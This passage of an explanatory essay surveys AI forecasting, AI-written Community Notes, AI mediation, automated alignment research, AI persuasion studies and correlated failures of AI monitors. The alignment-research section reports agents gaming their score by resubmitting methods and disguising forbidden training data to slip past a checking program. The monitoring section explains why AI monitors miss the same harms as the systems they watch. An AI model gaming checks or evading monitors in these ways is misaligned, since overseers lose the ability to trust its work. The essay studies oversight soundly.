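ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, adjusts these scores for question difficulty, then converts them to an index. According to Epoch AI, 100 is a perfect score on this index and an uninformed guess scores 50. Some questions, such as whether a particular political event will happen, come from prediction websites. A program generates others from economic and other data.

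In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap this large 41 per cent of the time. Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction websites, which often require judgement about one-off events. Progress was faster than the institute had expected in its earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, which projected parity in November 2026, with a wide margin of error.

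Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that the superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the comparison depends on how ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, concedes that the comparison grows less reliable with time.

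The forecasting website Metaculus gives people and AI systems the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out luck. Four of the professionals beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professional team had won by 20 points.

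In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such results to exhibition matches. The Metaculus team contest and ForecastBench are better evidence that AI forecasts about as well as the best people on these questions.

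AI also produces forecasts much faster than people do. Telling the Future estimates that an AI can do a week of the writer's research and analysis in half an hour. An agency that used to wait weeks for a panel of superforecasters could have an answer the same day. One system also read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia.

Tests of AI forecasting have to use questions that resolve soon. In spring 2026, for example, Metaculus scored its bots on 297 questions, all due to resolve between January and May. Nobody can yet grade today's forecasts of how AI will affect employment by 2035.

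Forecasts of rare events are hard to grade even when the outcomes are known quickly. Suppose 20 unrelated disasters each have a 2 per cent chance of happening this year. One forecaster correctly says 2 per cent for each, and another says 0.1 per cent. There is a two-in-three chance that none happens, and the second forecaster would then score better despite understating each risk twentyfold. It would take hundreds of such questions to distinguish the two reliably. For an unprecedented event, there may be no similar events to compare it with.

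Officials choosing a response need conditional forecasts, such as how much fraud there will be if banks delay large transfers and how much if they don't. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions. Experts expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind superforecasters. The institute was preparing a new test.

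Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. For example, banks might delay transfers only when fraud is already rising, so the forecast could correctly link delays with more fraud even if delays reduce fraud. An authority that doesn't know the effect of its own measures cannot use predictor feedback, even if its AI predicts elections well.

### Corrections that arrive after the post has spread

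On the social network X, volunteers add corrections to misleading posts through a programme called Community Notes. Any volunteer can propose a note, and others rate it. X shows the note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful, which in practice takes about ten ratings. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports a field test in which the human-written notes that succeeded took a median of 5.9 hours to be shown to everyone.

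A delay of a few hours can greatly reduce the share of a post's reposts that a Community Note prevents. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite a finding that reposts fall by 46 per cent once a note appears. Suppose that, without a note, a post would gain half of its reposts in the first six hours, then half of the remainder in each six hours after that. A note added after six hours would prevent 23 per cent of all the reposts, and one added after three hours would prevent 33 per cent.

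*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, June 2025) proposed letting AI write notes while people decided which ones appeared. It suggested that this might provide context for "orders of magnitude more content". X opened Community Notes to AI writers that September. A year later, the daily number of helpful notes had risen by 86 per cent, according to Miller and colleagues, who work on the programme. Other changes at X may have contributed to the increase.

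Most AI notes come from the team's own program, the Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 52 per cent of the notes that contributors judged helpful while using 22 per cent of their ratings. It uses fewer ratings because it predicts which posts are worth a note and deletes its own notes when early ratings are poor. On posts where someone else also proposed a note, its note came first 60 per cent of the time.

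The program still has to wait for people before and after it writes a note. It finds posts through feeds that X builds from users' requests for notes and other signs of doubt, such as questions to X's chatbot. The median post was ten hours old when it entered the smallest feed, which requires the most requests, and three hours old when it entered the largest. After the program submits a note, it waits for people to rate it. Li and Bakker found that successful notes from their own AI writer took a median of 7.4 hours to reach helpful status, longer than human-written notes, partly because the AI submitted them later and they attracted fewer ratings. AI shortens the drafting, so the remaining delay comes mostly from the time people take to notice the post and agree on the note.

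AI and human writers often cover different posts. Among posts with a helpful note, 42 per cent had notes only from AI and 30 per cent only from people. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. Volunteers may also have stopped writing notes they would once have written, which would make the gain smaller than it looks.

The Community Writer learns from earlier ratings to write notes that raters like, so it will learn to be accurate if they check the sources, or to sound confident if they reward that instead. Since February 2026, contributors have also been able to suggest changes to drafts by X's chatbot Grok, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). This lets them explain what is wrong with a draft, but it takes more of their time.

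### Mediators for people who disagree

Once people have noticed a problem, they may take years to agree on a response. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is designed to help small groups find common ground. Each participant writes an opinion. One language model drafts statements for the group, and a second predicts how strongly each person would endorse them. Participants then criticise the top-ranked statement, and the system revises it.

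Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues published the first results for the AI mediator in 2024, from experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56 per cent of the time, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The AI's statements included minority views as well as the majority's. The human mediators had a financial incentive to write good statements but were not professionals, so the result does not show that the system could replace an experienced negotiator.

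Participants' views also converged more when the system mediated than in discussions without a mediator, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Tessler and colleagues found similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the British public.

Later work has mostly extended or criticised the system. Tessler and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, ask whether it could help combine broad participation, serious discussion and equal influence, which the political scientist James Fishkin described as hard to achieve together. In a group of a thousand, each person would need almost 17 hours to read everyone else's opinions at a minute per opinion. A mediator can condense those opinions into a few statements.

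Participants in AI-mediated deliberation still have to read statements, write replies and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI speeds up the mediator without reducing this work, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but people who haven't heard the other side's reasons themselves may reject the compromise their representatives reach.

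Critics also question whether the system should aim for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's objection that Habermas did not make consensus the goal of discussion. Palomo Hernández adds that choosing what the system optimises is already a political choice. In Ogburn's example, a statement that both employers and injured workers could accept might have left the unfair liability rules in place.

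Some public bodies already use AI in public consultations. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, voted on about 4,000 proposals for the area's future, and AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit summarised the results. The consultation ran on Polis, which groups participants by how they vote and shows which proposals appeal to people who otherwise disagree. Officials had a list of popular ideas within weeks, but they still had to decide what to do and find the money.

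### AI that repairs AI

The clearest evidence of faster repair comes from AI research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. For each fault, five agents read earlier research, proposed and tried training methods, and shared their results.

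Each method had about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. The agents' score for a test was the share of the possible improvement that they achieved,

(score after training − score before) / (best possible score − score before).

A model that improved from 60 to 80 out of 100 would therefore score 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores across three to five tests, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. This discouraged the agents from fixing one symptom and ignoring the others. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

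The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, they helped with almost every fault.

For seven of the faults, 28 human researchers proposed methods of their own, with up to eight hours to develop each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, at about $4 an hour per agent compared with $150 for a researcher. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could try roughly 150 methods and learn from the results, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. The experiment shows how quickly agents can search for a repair, but not that they have better ideas than people.

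A further experiment came closer to what Carlsmith's safety loop requires, which is for an AI to improve a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours finding training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on a behavioural audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten faults, so it does not show that the two versions were about equally safe overall.

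The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent, counting only cases that Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed on review. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Some agents disguised forbidden training data to get it past the program that checked their plans. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report as the best came from cheating, but an agent that tried harder to avoid detection might have done better.

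Automated researchers need a test to improve against, and someone has to notice a fault before anyone can write a test for it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, and restoring the old model took only about a day. Automated researchers would help more with faults that older versions share, because restoring an older version would not remove them.

Bowkis and colleagues warn of misleading safety assessments, which are a danger mainly in work that people cannot easily check. Chen and colleagues chose faults with established tests partly to avoid this danger. They expect repairs to take longer when a fault appears only in agent tasks that last days, because each trial then takes days instead of minutes.

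### The same abilities in the service of persuasion

The ability that lets AI explain an error also lets it defend that error. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in almost 19,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message and rated it again. AI shifted their views by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, although the debaters had helped choose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 people who tried to persuade others on political issues did better than AI's average.

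AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching.

Persuasion depended more on how many factual claims someone made than on how many were accurate. Participants' impression that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were wrong. A company that profits from an error could use AI to give customers or officials many plausible reasons not to correct it. Campaigners could use the same tools to expose the error, but being right would help them little unless someone checked the claims.

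AI also changed what people did, persuading participants to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. However, a 12.9-point shift in political views had shrunk to 1.9 points when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The conversations also lasted about 14 minutes, longer than most people would spend on a stranger's political messages without being paid.

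These findings make the Habermas Machine's results harder to interpret. If people's views converge after they read well-written statements by an AI, they may have understood one another better, or the AI may have persuaded them. A public forum could make such persuasion less likely by limiting the length and speed of AI messages and having someone check their claims.

### What the tools leave to people

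Better tools do not give anyone the power to act. A more accurate forecast of the next dust explosion would not have shortened OSHA's rule-making procedure. Community Notes works as quickly as it does partly because X has already decided that a note appears when contributors agree. An agency could similarly decide in advance which forecast or alert will trigger an inspection, although the rule would have to allow for false alarms.

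People who can act on a forecast also need a reason to do so. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of the forecasting company Preseen says hedge funds are the quickest buyers because they can move fast when they see a chance to make money. Another company, Mantic, has worked for the British government. But an official who acts on a warning may get little credit if the disaster never happens, because nobody can see what the response prevented.

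Trust is harder to get right because people can trust a tool too much as well as too little. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate experiment in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation when AI would help to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Participants did not get to judge what the AI produced, so experience might change their minds. Until it does, people who object to AI mediators will probably be underrepresented in the deliberations those mediators run, even if the mediators are designed to include dissenting views.

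## Whether AI monitors fail together with the systems they watch

An AI monitor can catch another system's mistake only if it does not make the same mistake itself. Engineers met this problem in machines with backup parts and call it common-mode failure, in which one shared cause defeats several supposedly independent safeguards. The computer scientists Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that carried three copies of one system to survive a failure. The same kind of vibration affected all three, and the aircraft crashed.

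Spare parts protect well against wear because two pumps seldom wear out at the same time, but a copy of a program has the same design faults as the original. Even separately developed versions may not fail independently, according to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

### How much a second checker helps

Suppose two monitors each miss a share p of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, both miss p² of the actions. If their misses are correlated, the share that both miss is

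p² + ρp(1 − p),

where the correlation ρ is 0 for independent monitors and 1 for monitors that always miss the same actions. When each misses 5 per cent, two independent monitors together miss 0.25 per cent. With a correlation of 0.6, they miss about 3.1 per cent, more than twelve times as many.

| Each monitor misses | Both miss, per million harmful actions, if independent | With a correlation of 0.1 | With a correlation of 0.6 |
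|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 7,250 | 31,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,090 | 6,040 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 101 | 600 |

The better the monitors are, the more a small correlation multiplies their joint misses. In the last row, a correlation of only 0.1 makes joint misses about a hundred times as common as they would be if the monitors failed independently. Testing can hardly rule out such a correlation. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence in software that must almost never fail. To confirm a rate of one joint miss per million, a company would have to observe several million harmful actions and know that it had found them all.

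The formula also applies to a system and its monitor. If each gets 5 per cent of cases wrong, the monitor would miss 5 per cent of the system's mistakes if their errors were independent, but 62 per cent if their errors had a correlation of 0.6.

### Programs written apart that fail together

In the late 1970s, engineers proposed making software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests.

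Knight and Leveson then ran a million more tests. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have coincided only about 127 times.

Some students had made the same mistakes. For example, more than one overlooked a way that three points can lie on a straight line. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined each appeared in programs from both universities, so working in different places had not prevented them. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs, and they did not conclude that voting was useless.

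In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used 23 models to generate 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, there were 429 on which two or more of these 48 programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different programming languages hardly helped. Shape of Code's counts for each language imply that, on at least 416 of the 429 tests, two or more programs failed in each language.

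Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson, who had used the same specification, thought it was not to blame. Either way, all the programmers worked from one document, so the same misreading can recur in any number of versions.

### An outage that protective software caused

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike updated Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. More than 8 million Windows systems crashed and kept restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

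CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of detection rule, which CrowdStrike had defined as having 21 inputs even though Falcon, its software on customers' computers, supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the last input, so Falcon never needed to read it. The July update included a rule that required a particular value, so Falcon tried to read a 21st input that did not exist, which crashed Windows.

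CrowdStrike had a separate program to check updates before release. It approved the faulty update because it relied on the same mistaken definition and assumed that 21 inputs would arrive. The automated tests also missed the fault because they accepted any value in the last field.

The outage spread widely because airlines, banks and hospitals with little else in common had all bought the same security software. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but many of the crashed computers needed repair by hand. Ten days later, the number of Windows computers online and running Falcon was back to about 99 per cent of its usual level.

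CrowdStrike's faulty update contained ordinary pattern-matching rules, not an AI model. An AI monitor with the power to suspend agents at thousands of firms could do similar damage if every copy received a bad update at once. CrowdStrike now releases rule updates in stages, so that a fault can appear in a small group first. This slows the response to new attacks, because the last customers wait longer for protection.

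### Language models that make the same mistakes

Using a second supplier's model to check the first may not give a firm an independent check, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

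Part of this agreement may be harmless. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. If the answer key is wrong, two models that give the right answer will also seem to share an error. As models improve, such cases will make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models match résumés to job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used 20 different models, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, but a good applicant whom one model underrates is less likely to find another firm that corrects the mistake.

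Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied models that judge other models. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore measured similarity as agreement beyond chance,

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

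Their version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and allows for how confident each model is.

Nine AI judges marked 39 models' answers to exam questions without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher scores to models more like themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. After controlling for the models' accuracy, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, one Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model had scored higher, with 51 per cent against the smaller Qwen model's 41 per cent.

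Goel and colleagues then grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. This is unfortunate for oversight, because people are likely to rely more on AI monitors as AI systems become harder for people to check.

A further formula shows how little a large panel may add. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

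n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families, which makes them worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth less than 2.6.

The nine judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. It was right 72 per cent of the time, almost the same as the best single judge. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9 per cent of cases. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some answers counted as wrong may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

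These experiments measured answers to set questions. Monitors that follow an agent through days of work might share more or fewer errors.

### Forecasts that err in the same direction

Forecasting can be used to test whether errors shared by AI systems also spread to people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were less accurate than the systems that now match superforecasters. Spiro defined each error as the stated probability minus the outcome. Errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 between pairs of models, so by the formula for panels, the three forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

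Such correlations overstate how many faults the models share, because events that nobody could foresee also make errors correlate. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads will have identical errors on every toss, although neither has made a mistake. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically had correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research, but the comparison is fair only if the questions were about equally unpredictable.

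The models may also have seen some of the outcomes in their training data. Spiro flagged 154 questions that all three models answered correctly with extreme confidence. Without them, the average correlation was 0.78, almost the same as before, so obvious leakage does not explain the result.

Spiro did not detect the models' errors spreading to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Metaculus users' forecasts moved slightly towards the models' answers, but their movement towards the true outcomes explained this shift. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus users are also more practised at forecasting than most people who ask a chatbot about the future.

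Before ChatGPT appeared, people already tended to err on the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Five topics are too few to prove much, but the pattern would make sense if the models learned human biases from what people write. A person and a model that check each other may therefore share some errors even if neither has influenced the other.

### Where the shared errors come from

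Language models learn from much of the same public text, so a mistake that is common online can reach all of them. Developers then train them in similar ways to give answers that people find helpful. Most models also share the same basic design, the transformer. Spiro suggests that all three lead models to make the same mistakes, but does not separate their effects. Goel and colleagues found that mistakes converged more strongly in models trained to follow instructions, which points to the later training as one cause. Their preliminary analysis also suggests that changing the basic design may not be enough to make models' mistakes differ.

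A model retrained from a different random starting point still makes errors that correlate with the original's. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in this way had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The main panel of ten judges was worth about 3.5 independent votes.

Developers also train models on the output of other models. Vicuna, an open model released in 2023, was trained on conversations people had with ChatGPT. When one model labels training data for another, the second can pick up the first one's blind spots. A monitor trained on the output of the system it watches would be especially likely to miss that system's mistakes.

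A few companies supply most of the leading models, and models with different names can share an origin. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked which kinds of difference between models go with fewer shared failures. They collected about 190,000 answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. For each pair, they measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They also used file compression to measure how much the models differed in the way they put text together. Two texts with common patterns take up less space when a program compresses them together than when it compresses them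 separately, and Tieman and Markou removed the part of this effect that came from using the same characters.

Tieman and Markou then measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks, using a scale where 0 is the rate expected by chance. The pairs closest in meaning and those furthest apart both scored 0.14. On the compression measure, the score fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. After they controlled for ability and meaning, the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.22) but had the same direction on all ten benchmarks. A buyer who chooses two monitors because they express different opinions may therefore gain little protection. Tieman and Markou have not tested whether choosing models by the compression measure would produce a better panel.

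### Checks that fail for different reasons

Monitors from different developers are somewhat less likely to fail together. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 configurations of AI judges to check labels for online shopping. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. If two monitors each missed 5 per cent of harmful actions, both would miss 2.8 per cent at the higher correlation and 1.9 per cent at the lower one. Choosing a monitor from a different family would prevent about a third of the joint misses, but there would still be more than seven times as many as if the monitors' errors were independent. A company that did this would have to pay for a second system and might have to show confidential records to a competitor.

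Two monitors also raise more false alarms than one if either can trigger an alarm alone. If each wrongly flags 1 per cent of 100,000 harmless records, independent monitors will together flag 1,990 of them. With a correlation of 0.6, the total falls to about 1,400, so staff spend less time on false alarms, although correlated monitors also catch fewer harmful records.

Human reviewers can provide a more independent check, especially if they judge a case before seeing the monitor's verdict. On the datasets where Kohli's nine AI judges were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8. The comparison is biased towards people, because a human majority defined the right answers. Human review is also slow. If each record takes 15 minutes, reading a random sample of 300 records a week takes 75 hours.

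Formal proof avoids the problem of shared training data, so a proof checker such as Lean is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model. People still have to make sure that what is being proved is the right thing. CrowdStrike's checking program had a similar weakness, because it compared the update with a mistaken definition. A proof that Falcon never read beyond the end of its data would have ruled out the crash. Programmers can state that requirement precisely, but nobody can define fair treatment of benefit claimants as precisely.

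Real-world outcomes are the most independent check because they do not depend on any model's judgement. A bank can compare its monitor's warnings with the money customers lost, much as researchers checked Epic's sepsis tool against patients' records. An organisation can also use such records to measure the correlation between its monitors. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each AI judge against verified answers for every model it judges.

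AI judges can replace only part of this verified data. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, statistical corrections can at most halve the amount of verified data needed. Waiting for outcomes also delays the response further, which does the most damage when the harm compounds.

### Whether correlated monitors are better than none

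Monitors that share errors can still be useful together. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, adding a second monitor reduces missed harmful actions from 5 per cent to 3.1 per cent. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel did better than any of them alone. Ron and colleagues found that letting three AI-written programs vote reduced failures from an average of 387 per million tests to 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed.

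Voting can also make results worse if weaker judges outvote a better one. On one of Kohli's datasets, the panel was right 77.7 per cent of the time and its best member 84.2 per cent. A company with one very good monitor may therefore gain more from improving it than from adding several mediocre ones.

A greater danger is that people will rely on correlated monitors as if they were independent. Suppose a company adds a second monitor whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the first's, then doubles the number of agents it runs because it feels safer. If harmful actions also double, the number it misses will rise by 24%. With independent monitors, it could have run up to 20 times as many agents without missing more.

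Companies may also use the second monitor to replace human reviewers. A human reviewer might miss 20 per cent of harmful actions, four times as many as an AI monitor. If her misses are independent of the first monitor's, the two together will miss 1 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for the pair of AI monitors. She is a better second check than another AI monitor if the correlation between her misses and the first monitor's is below about 0.24. However, few companies could afford to have people read every record.
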